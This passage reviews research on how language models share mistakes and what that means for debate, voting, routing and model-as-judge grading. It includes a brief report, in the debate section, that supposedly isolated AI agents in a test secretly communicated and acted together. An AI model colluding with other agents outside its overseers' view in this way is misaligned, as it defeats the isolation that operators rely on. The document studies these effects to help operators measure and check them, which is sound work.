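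Work from 2026 looks at when debate does better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and others that debate can beat voting if at least one response already points strongly to the right answer. The experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026) are consistent with that proof, since debate brought larger gains when the first answers left more correct proposals for it to pick up. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting with more varied answers and giving confident copies more influence. The second proposal requires confident answers to be right more often, and Althoubi's results give reason to doubt that they are. In the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on, final answers given with greater confidence were more likely to be wrong.

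*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) suggests training models to judge the arguments they see. If the judgement of a copy of the model favours the truth even slightly, the copy's chance of being right should rise with each round of debate. Debate would then do more than pool votes, but the copies would still share any systematic errors in that judgement.

An operator who uses debate already has the copies' first answers and can count them. If the discussion then reverses a clear majority, a person can check whether a copy found a better argument or an error spread. This comparison works only if the copies gave their first answers without communicating. Operators have to verify this, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had communicated and acted together.

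## How often different language models make the same mistake

A second language model can correct a mistake that the first one repeats in most of its runs, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers can easily measure how often models from different companies share mistakes, because public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common set of questions, often publish every model's answer to every question.

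### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

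When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

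When two models are both wrong, the rate at which their answers agree measures how often the failure would go unnoticed because the answers match. It does not measure how often both models are wrong. Two models that each miss 10% of questions might fail together on 1% of questions or on 10%, and have the same agreement rate in both cases.

Some pairs were almost indistinguishable. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. They then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to the agreement rate when the others stay the same:

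| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair with nothing in common | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +7 points | +2 points |
| Same architecture | +8 points | no data |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5 points | +14 points |

("Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean, or roughly the top sixth of models.) Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than which company made the model. But many of Helm's models are proprietary, with secret architectures, so part of accuracy's apparent effect may come from common ancestry that the data doesn't show.

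In a third comparison, 20 models rated from 1 to 10 how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves and counted any difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors always rise and fall together. More accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors.

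Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had already found the same pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of over 12,000 difficult questions. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular wrong answer to each question. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on a typical question around 60% of the models gave the same wrong answer.

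Bradley also compared the models in pairs. The median pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, by 13 standard deviations. This is overwhelming evidence that the models' errors are connected, but not necessarily that the connection is strong, because both models in the median pair missed nearly 4,600 of the same questions, enough to reveal even a slight tendency. By a rough calculation, 13 standard deviations would correspond to the same wrong answer on about 19% of those questions, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues' 42% is much higher, although their Hugging Face questions came from the same family of tests as Bradley's.

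### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that subtracts this effect. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

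Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, averaged over all questions. If a model divides its confidence among several options, the calculation uses its probability for each one. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and every question has *k* options, it is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

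Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If both are right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 6%, observed agreement is 76% and CAPA is 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. Unlike the agreement rate on wrong answers, CAPA also rises when two models fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers, because they are then also right on the same questions.

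Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models from other companies in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies are not fully independent evidence because both drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will mark those mistakes as correct.

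Suppose a judge would answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and it grades a model that answers 60% correctly by accepting only the answers that match its own. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of that 15%, as an average pair on Helm does, the judge accepts 55% + 9% = 64% of the model's answers, 4 points more than the model's accuracy. If their wrong answers matched only as often as chance predicts, one third of the time, the judge would accept exactly 60%.

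The judge also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so it underrates models that are better than it is. Kim and colleagues found both overrating and underrating when they used leading models' answers in place of the answer key. The overrating was often worst for weaker models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

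Much of the 0.84 correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high scores. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and larger judges tended to have lower ones. This is good evidence that choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee fair grading, but it doesn't prove that similarity itself causes the higher scores. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

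### When many employers use similar models

Shared errors can also affect people whom several models assess separately. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that rank applicants with language models and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

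Good employers should agree about plainly unsuitable applicants, so random ranking is a poor ideal. A second simulation therefore took account of the human ratings and let each firm hire one person. The best applicants were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same model. They were most likely to find one when each firm used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models had more in common than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

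The successful applicants, however, were better off when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted them and they could choose the job they liked most. A shared model also made sending more applications less useful. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired under random ranking, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

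### The effective number of votes

A common way to express shared errors is to ask how many independent models would be as useful as the panel. If *n* estimates have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

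Ten models with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with the same ρ would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

The formula comes from survey research. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to nine models, from seven companies, that judged whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses it for 21 judges of product labels, including some that are the same model with different prompts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses it for rough numerical estimates. It could also be applied to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

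| Task | Models or judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Relations between statements | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because an event that surprises every forecaster gives them all errors in the same direction, even if each made the best possible forecast. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models still look unusually alike.

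Using different models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In the study of numerical estimates, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them would be equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers.

The formula describes the variance of an average, and it does not give the error rate of a majority vote. Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 1.5. But the errors could overlap in very different ways:

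| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 13.5% |
| Exactly one wrong | 13.5% | 0% |
| Majority wrong | 5.5% | 14.5% |

Compared with using a single model, voting cuts the error rate by nearly half in the first case and raises it by nearly half in the second. An operator can only tell how well voting works by tallying the models' actual votes.

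Kohli tested a panel of nine judges on 1,000 pairs of statements. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than each of its judges, although its effective number of independent judges is only slightly higher than that of Kohli's panel.

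Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall, about 7% on the first test, but this conclusion depends on measuring difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. The 51 questions that all nine judges missed were extremely difficult if difficulty is measured by the share of models that fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

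The nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If they had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimity was still a good sign overall on Kohli's questions, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the judges disagreed, but it was far weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar AI systems, recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign.

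### Why models share mistakes

These results could have several causes, which are hard to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with another kind of automated judge, reports that both repeated nearly the same confident errors. It lists five possible reasons, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data cannot distinguish them.

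Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared mistakes. Most language models learn from large collections of internet text, and *RAL2M* (2026) attributes the dependence between models to overlap among these collections. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models on different text, which is expensive. Goel and colleagues offer indirect evidence from the Falcon3 family, which includes both a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) and a model with a newer architecture called Mamba. Before instruction training, the Falcon transformer had a CAPA of only 0.02 to 0.04 with transformers from two other companies. For the versions trained to follow instructions, it was 0.16 to 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that the companies used similar instruction data. The Mamba model's CAPA with the other companies' transformers also rose, but by less,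 from 0.01–0.02 to 0.06–0.07. This small comparison suggests that training may matter more than architecture.

Companies also build models by adapting existing ones, as Meta did when it added vision to a text model, or by distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. Some kind of copying is the most likely explanation for pairs of models that agree on over 99% of their shared errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for shared errors in general. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was smaller (0.44 compared with 0.39), and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. The study of numerical estimates found no clear family effect. These results don't rule out distillation between companies, which would make their models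 alike without any public record of it.

Test writers also contribute to shared mistakes by including wrong options meant to tempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each without showing it the passages, and on three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, includes both near misses and unrelated options. In Arabic, models chose the near misses more often, but in Amharic, where they did little better than guessing, they chose all types of wrong option about equally often.

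Tempting wrong options could partly explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Suppose a question has one correct option, one tempting wrong one and two absurd ones. Weak models that can't rule anything out spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, so two that are both wrong agree a third of the time. Strong models know enough to reject the absurd options, so whenever they are wrong, they choose the same answer. But tempting options can't be the whole explanation, because models also share errors on tasks without set options, such as numerical estimates and the coding agents' circle fault.

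### Faulty answer keys

An error in the answer key makes accurate models look as if they share mistakes. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out that the same wrong label is used to grade every model. If two models both give the right answer, the test records two identical errors. Weak models are less likely to find the right answer, so a faulty key creates fewer of these false shared mistakes among them.

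Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two equally good models make completely independent errors and choose at random among the wrong options. Their apparent agreement still depends heavily on how good they are:

| True accuracy of each model | Both count as wrong | Same answer when both count as wrong | Apparent correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
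| 60% | 178 questions | 36% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 65 questions | 50% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 31 questions | 89% | 0.35 |

For the best pair, nearly all of the apparent shared mistakes are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. A correlation of 0.35 would also limit the effective number of votes to 2.8, even though these models make their mistakes independently. An answer key that is wrong on only 3% of questions can therefore produce a trend like the one Kim and Goel found.

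Real benchmarks contain such errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel searched seven benchmarks for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the answer key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong label. Some errors had spread from one benchmark to another, including errors in the key of MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that Bradley and Goel used.

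This method treats agreement among strong models as evidence that the answer key is wrong, and Land and Bikel relied mainly on other language models to confirm the errors. If all the strong models made the same mistake, the method could flag a correct answer as wrong. Land and Bikel inspected some of the flagged questions by hand, but only people with the relevant knowledge can settle difficult cases.

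In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked 152 cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol had been graded wrong on every attempt, taken from three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams. The model was actually wrong in four. In the other 148, the question or its answer key was defective, or the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because the model wrote 1/(3√6) instead of √6/18. A grader with this fault rejects the same correct answer from every model, so it creates false shared errors just as a wrong key does.

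Physicists removed or repaired flawed questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. When researchers graded the answers again, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41% to 65%. Ansari and colleagues did not measure how often these three leading models gave the same wrong answers, but the similar gains suggest that the same flaws in the questions had lowered all three scores.

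Human ratings can make models' errors correlate, as a faulty answer key can. In the résumé task, each model's error was the difference between its rating and the researchers' rating. If the researchers' ratings contained as much random variation as each model's did, the errors of two unrelated models would have a correlation of 0.5, because any odd rating by the researchers would count as an error by both models.

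There is also good evidence that faulty answer keys are not always the main cause of shared mistakes. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer. Six had a wrong key or more than one correct option, but Bradley considers most of the other labels sound. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Kohli's judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. The programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested failed together even though the problems had precise specifications.

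Faulty answer keys matter most for the best models, which make so few real errors that mistakes in the key can outnumber them. There is solid evidence that average models share errors, but the evidence that sharing increases with accuracy will remain weaker until someone repeats the comparison on questions that experts have checked.

### Fewer errors, more of them shared

Even if better models do share more of their errors, they have fewer errors to share. How often two models make the same mistake depends on three things: how often the first is wrong, how often the second is wrong on the same questions, and how often their wrong answers match. Here is an invented example with a weaker pair that errs independently and a stronger pair that doesn't:

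| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Second is also wrong when the first is | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong answers match | 33% | 80% |
| Same mistake, out of all questions | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Questions on which the models disagree | 48% | 4.6% |

The stronger pair makes the same mistake less often, despite its much higher overlap. It also disagrees on only 4.6% of questions, while the weaker pair disagrees on nearly half, all of which an operator would have to send to a person. The hiring simulation had a similar result, with firms doing best when they used the latest models.

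The second model adds much less protection in the stronger pair. Comparing the two models' answers reveals 52% of the first model's errors in that pair, compared with 90% in the weaker pair. The stronger models each make one-sixth as many errors as the weaker ones, but their rate of undetected mistakes is only a fifth lower. If the stronger models erred independently and chose at random among three wrong options, that rate would be 0.08% instead of 2.4%.

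Choosing the most accurate models is therefore a sensible start, but it doesn't always produce the best panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case, the most accurate models are the best choice if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a more varied group of weaker models can do better. But variety can't help with questions that every available model gets wrong. Researchers have measured how common such questions are in a pool of 67 language models.

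## What voting and routing gained across 67 language models

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. It limits both majority votes and routers, which are programs that read each question and choose which model answers it. A June 2026 preprint by a single author at a company measured β in pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers and compared it with the gains from voting and routing.

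### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Suppose a system always outputs the answer of one of its members. On a share β of questions all of those answers are wrong, so the output is wrong too, and

accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

An imaginary selector called the oracle, which picks a right answer whenever any model gave one, reaches this ceiling exactly. Subtracting the best model's accuracy from the ceiling gives the most that any vote or router could add:

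largest possible gain = share of questions the best model gets wrong − β.

If the best model misses 10% of questions and β is 4%, the largest possible gain is 6 percentage points. An operator can calculate this from past answers before building anything. This limit does not apply to systems that read the members' answers and write a new one, because the new answer may be right when all the others were wrong.

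Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β, just as they do not determine a majority's error rate. Take two pools of three models, A, B and C, and four equally common questions:

| Question | Models that fail in the first pool | Models that fail in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one. The accuracies are therefore the same, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is zero in the first pool and 25% in the second.

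A low β doesn't mean voting works, either. The first pool has a perfect ceiling, but its majority is wrong on three of the four questions, while the second pool's majority is wrong on only one.

### Questions that defeated every model

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
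| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, options shown | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Graduate science, options withheld | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | – | 87.3% |

The 330 mathematics problems are those that all 67 models answered from MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. To see whether pairwise correlations would have predicted the 17 shared failures, the author simulated 67 models with the measured error rates and, as nearly as possible, the measured correlation between every pair. The simulation used a multivariate normal distribution, a common choice when only pairwise correlations are known. All the simulated models failed together on 2.3% of problems, or about 8 of the 330.

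The prediction was too low because this distribution doesn't include a fixed group of problems that every model gets wrong. The simulated all-wrong rate therefore keeps falling toward zero as the pool grows, whereas the real rate can't fall below the share of problems in that group. The author also ran a simpler simulation, with one correlation for all pairs, on random subsets of the pool. Its predicted all-wrong rate was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for the full pool of 67.

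Ten faulty answer keys among the 330 problems would account for most of the gap between the observed and simulated rates. The author reports no manual check of the 17 problems and acknowledges that the automatic grader can penalise wordy answers.

The mathematics scores are also surprisingly low. The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the problems, but *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* had already considered models that solve about 98% of such problems at the first attempt. The 330 problems may be harder than the rest of the set. The author also left out model versions built for long reasoning, to keep the answers short enough to grade automatically. Existing models may therefore be able to solve some of the 17 problems if given more time.

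Faulty answer keys are less of a concern for the programming result, because the author kept only the 63 of 140 contest problems whose published solution passed the same tests as the models' programs. But there were only five problems that no model solved, so the estimate of β is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 17.6%. That puts the ceiling between 82% and 97%. The best model alone scored 82.5%, so the most that combining models could add is somewhere between nothing and 15 points.

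Every model got the same ten of 79 science questions wrong when the answer options were hidden, but at least one model got each question right when the options were shown. The author concludes that whether all models fail together depends on a question's format, not its subject.

Lucky guesses explain at least part of this. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong only about once in 3 million questions. The oracle counts a question as correct if even one model guesses right, so an all-wrong rate of zero doesn't show that any model knew the answer. The pool of models tested without options was also smaller, which by itself makes it more likely that every model fails.

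Single models do worse without answer options too. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. Some of that drop may come from defensible answers being marked wrong, since a question about the most likely diagnosis can have several when there are no options to narrow it down.

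Written answers are also harder to mark. For the science questions, five language models judged by majority vote whether each answer matched the reference. No model gave an accepted answer to ten of the questions under that rule. The number rose to 19 when all five judges had to accept an answer and fell to three when one judge was enough.

The preprint covers only tasks whose answers a program or a panel can mark, so its figures may not apply to advice, summaries or other everyday uses. Operators can measure β on their own questions, and doing so need not be expensive, since the preprint's reported experiments cost about $270.

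### Majority votes against the best member

In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best one was right 92.3% of the time and the oracle 96.7%. Across all 455 possible groups of three, the majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on hard tests and 2 points on tests that most of the models did well on. The main reason was that the models differed in quality, so two weaker models could outvote a stronger one, as in Machida's tests with traffic signs.

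The same thing happened with a larger panel in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, from October 2026. The benchmark includes 305 legal questions with four options each, which 15 models answered without internet access:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Oracle | 98.4% |

The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than the average member, but four of the 15 models were each more accurate than the vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly better than each of the other 14, so its lead was probably not just luck on these particular questions.

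The benchmark's researchers blame correlated errors, and a simple calculation supports them. If the 15 models had kept their individual accuracies but made independent errors, a majority would have been right on at least 98% of questions. Unequal quality alone therefore can't explain a score of 84.3%, and the models must often have been wrong on the same questions.

The researchers also argue that the models collectively "know" the answer, since at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. This is a weak argument because each question has only four options. If fifteen people guessed at random, then on 98.7% of questions at least one of them would be right.

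All 15 models missed the same five questions, and only some of these failures reflect a gap in legal knowledge. One question referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a disputed doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid.

Legal experts reviewed every question, and 93% of the accepted ones were edited at least once. One question that only one model answered correctly still had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)". No second group of experts coded the questions independently, so other errors may remain.

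Nananukul and Kejriwal had 12 models vote on 3,076 medical exam questions. The vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. They then tried every possible committee of these models, and the best four-model committee scored 89.4%.

That gain of 1.1 points is an upper limit for committees of this size. Nananukul and Kejriwal chose the best of the 495 possible four-model committees from a pool of 12, using the same questions they scored it on. An operator who had to choose a committee in advance would probably gain less and would still pay for four answers to every question.

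### Several models, or one model asked several times

An operator with a budget for six answers could ask six models once each or ask the best model six times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues for using different models. In its design, several models answer a request, and further models read all the answers and write improved ones. The paper reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one that GPT-4 wrote. A system made only of open models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

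Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models. Their version, Self-MoA, still has a model combine six answers, but all six come from one model. Self-MoA using WizardLM-2, the strongest of the six original models, scored 65.7% on the same test, while their comparison system with six different models scored 59.1%.

The individual scores suggest why. WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% alone, but the six models averaged only 37%, and the weakest scored 25.4%. Mixing them made the answers more varied and much worse. Li and colleagues then tested many combinations of models and sampling settings to separate the two effects. The table shows how many points the final score rose when either the average accuracy of the answers or their variety increased by one standard deviation:

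| Task | More accurate answers | More varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Predicting what code does | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both helped, but accuracy helped more on every task. Variety should therefore be most useful when the available models are about equally good.

The 67-model preprint compared combining answers from different models with combining repeated answers from one model, using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Combined answers from three different models were right 2.7 percentage points more often than three combined answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. The mixed panel was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the questions, by 1 to 5 points, but these comparisons reuse the same answers and are not independent.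 On mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues' own test with two equally good models was less favourable to mixing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each answered about 66% of general-knowledge questions correctly. Combining six answers gave these results:

| Source of the six answers | Accuracy |
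|---|---|
| All from Qwen | 69.0% |
| Three from each | 70.7% |
| All from Llama | 71.3% |

The mixture was better than using only Qwen but worse than using only Llama, although the two models were almost equally accurate alone. In another test, Li and colleagues started with 30 answers from Qwen and added a second model. Adding Llama improved the result by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5. Similar accuracy seems necessary for mixing to help, but it does not guarantee a gain.

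### Why routing recovered so little

A router sends each question to only one model, so weak models can't outvote strong ones. In the 15-model pool, a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points over the best model. The author trained a router on the words in each question and its subject area, then tested it on other questions. It gained 0.4 points, about 9% of what a perfect router would have gained, with a confidence interval that included zero.

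The router could improve on the best model in only 44 of every 1,000 questions, because the best model would answer 923 correctly and all the models would miss 33. Suppose a router sends 100 questions to the second-best model, including 22 of those 44, which is five times as many as a random choice would find. If the second-best model gets half of the 22 right, the system gains 11 correct answers. But the best model would have answered most of the other 78 correctly. If the second-best model gets 10 of those wrong, the net gain is one correct answer per 1,000 questions.

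Choosing a model by subject also doesn't help much if one model is best at everything. In the Colombian benchmark, the models' ranking hardly changed across ten areas of law. Some of the gap may also be impossible for any router to close, because the oracle's score includes questions that a model got right by guessing, and a router can't predict lucky guesses from the wording of a question.

Specialised models give a router more to work with. Li and colleagues tested three models, one strongest in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics, on an equal mix of the three tasks:

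| Source of the six answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best all-round model | 59.7% |
| The best mixture | 60.0% |
| The best model for each task | 62.7% |

The gain in the last row is for a router that is told which task each question belongs to. Mathematics problems are easy to distinguish from questions about code, so a real router could probably achieve most of that gain. It is much harder to predict which of two good general models will get a particular mathematics problem wrong.

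A cascade decides whether to use a second model after the first has answered. The 67-model preprint tested a cascade in which GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, answered each question five times. If its answers differed too much, the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano alone was right 74.8% of the time, and Opus alone 92.1%.

Suppose the operator wants 83.5% accuracy, halfway between the cheap model's accuracy and Opus's. If they chose questions at random, they would have to send half of them to Opus. If disagreement revealed every mistake by the cheap model, and Opus stayed as accurate on those questions as on the rest, sending about 9% would be enough. Disagreement didn't reveal every mistake, but a random right answer had more agreement than a random wrong one about 90% of the time.

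On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a random choice at the same cost. The advantage almost disappeared when the author added noise to the agreement signal. Even with a good signal, the benefit is mainly a lower price, since the preprint claims an advantage over using Opus for everything only up to the accuracy Opus reaches alone.

### Panels that beat their best member

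Some mixed panels have outperformed their best member, but they used more information than one equal vote per model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tested panels drawn from 13 models on a general-knowledge benchmark. The best model was wrong 15.1% of the time, and majority votes among the most accurate models did about the same. The paper's method builds a panel one model at a time, choosing the model whose responses add the most information about the right answer to what the panel already provides. It then selects the most probable answer given the whole pattern of responses. If two models usually make the same mistakes, for example, their agreement counts for little more than one vote.

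With six models, this method lowered the error rate to 14.1%. The improvement is small compared with the reported uncertainty of 0.7 points on each figure. It disappeared with nine models, perhaps because the method had to estimate many more relationships from the same data.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports a larger gain, using three small models and a separate program trained on questions with known answers to pick the best response. The program considered how similar the models' responses were, how reliable each model had been on that kind of question, and how one of the same models rated the reasoning in an additional check. Averaged over four benchmarks, the program was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote.

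A slightly weaker version of the program lost 5.1 points of accuracy when Kallem removed its measures of similarity between responses. Agreement therefore helped once the program had learned when to rely on it. But such a program needs labelled examples from the same kind of task, and the operator has to retrain it when the models change.

The study is weak evidence. It has one author and only 200 test questions per benchmark, and two of its examples don't fit the experiment because they describe answers from two models as the minority when there are only three models.

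*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) describes a system in which models assess each other over several rounds. Pecerskis and Smirnovs work for a company developing such systems. In each round, three different models propose answers, and each model divides up to 100 points between the other two answers without seeing which model wrote them. The system takes the square root of each share, so a model that gives all 100 points to one answer adds 1 to that answer's score, while an even split adds 0.71 to both. The models then see the scores and criticisms and try again. The system stops when the scores show enough agreement and outputs the highest-scoring answer.

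A panel of models with at most 21 billion parameters solved 80.0% of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and 71.2% of a set of hard programming problems. A panel of larger models solved 90.0% of the contest. Pecerskis and Smirnovs report that the panels did better than every one of their members. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Like debate, the method relies on right answers being easier to recognise than to find. One model's right answer can then lead the other two to switch to it, which a majority vote would not allow. The rounds can also lower β, because a model that was wrong at first may solve the problem after receiving a criticism. The ceiling then depends on the answers from every round, not just the three initial answers.

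Extra rounds can also eventually lower accuracy. Pecerskis and Smirnovs describe accuracy with a formula in which each round adds useful information but also more text to confuse the models. The panels stopped after 2.7 to 3.8 rounds on average, or roughly 8 to 11 proposed answers per problem, plus the assessments. To find out how much of the gain comes from using different models, researchers would have to give the best member the same number of attempts and the same chance to criticise its own answers.

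## Consensus rules that tolerate faulty models or decline to answer

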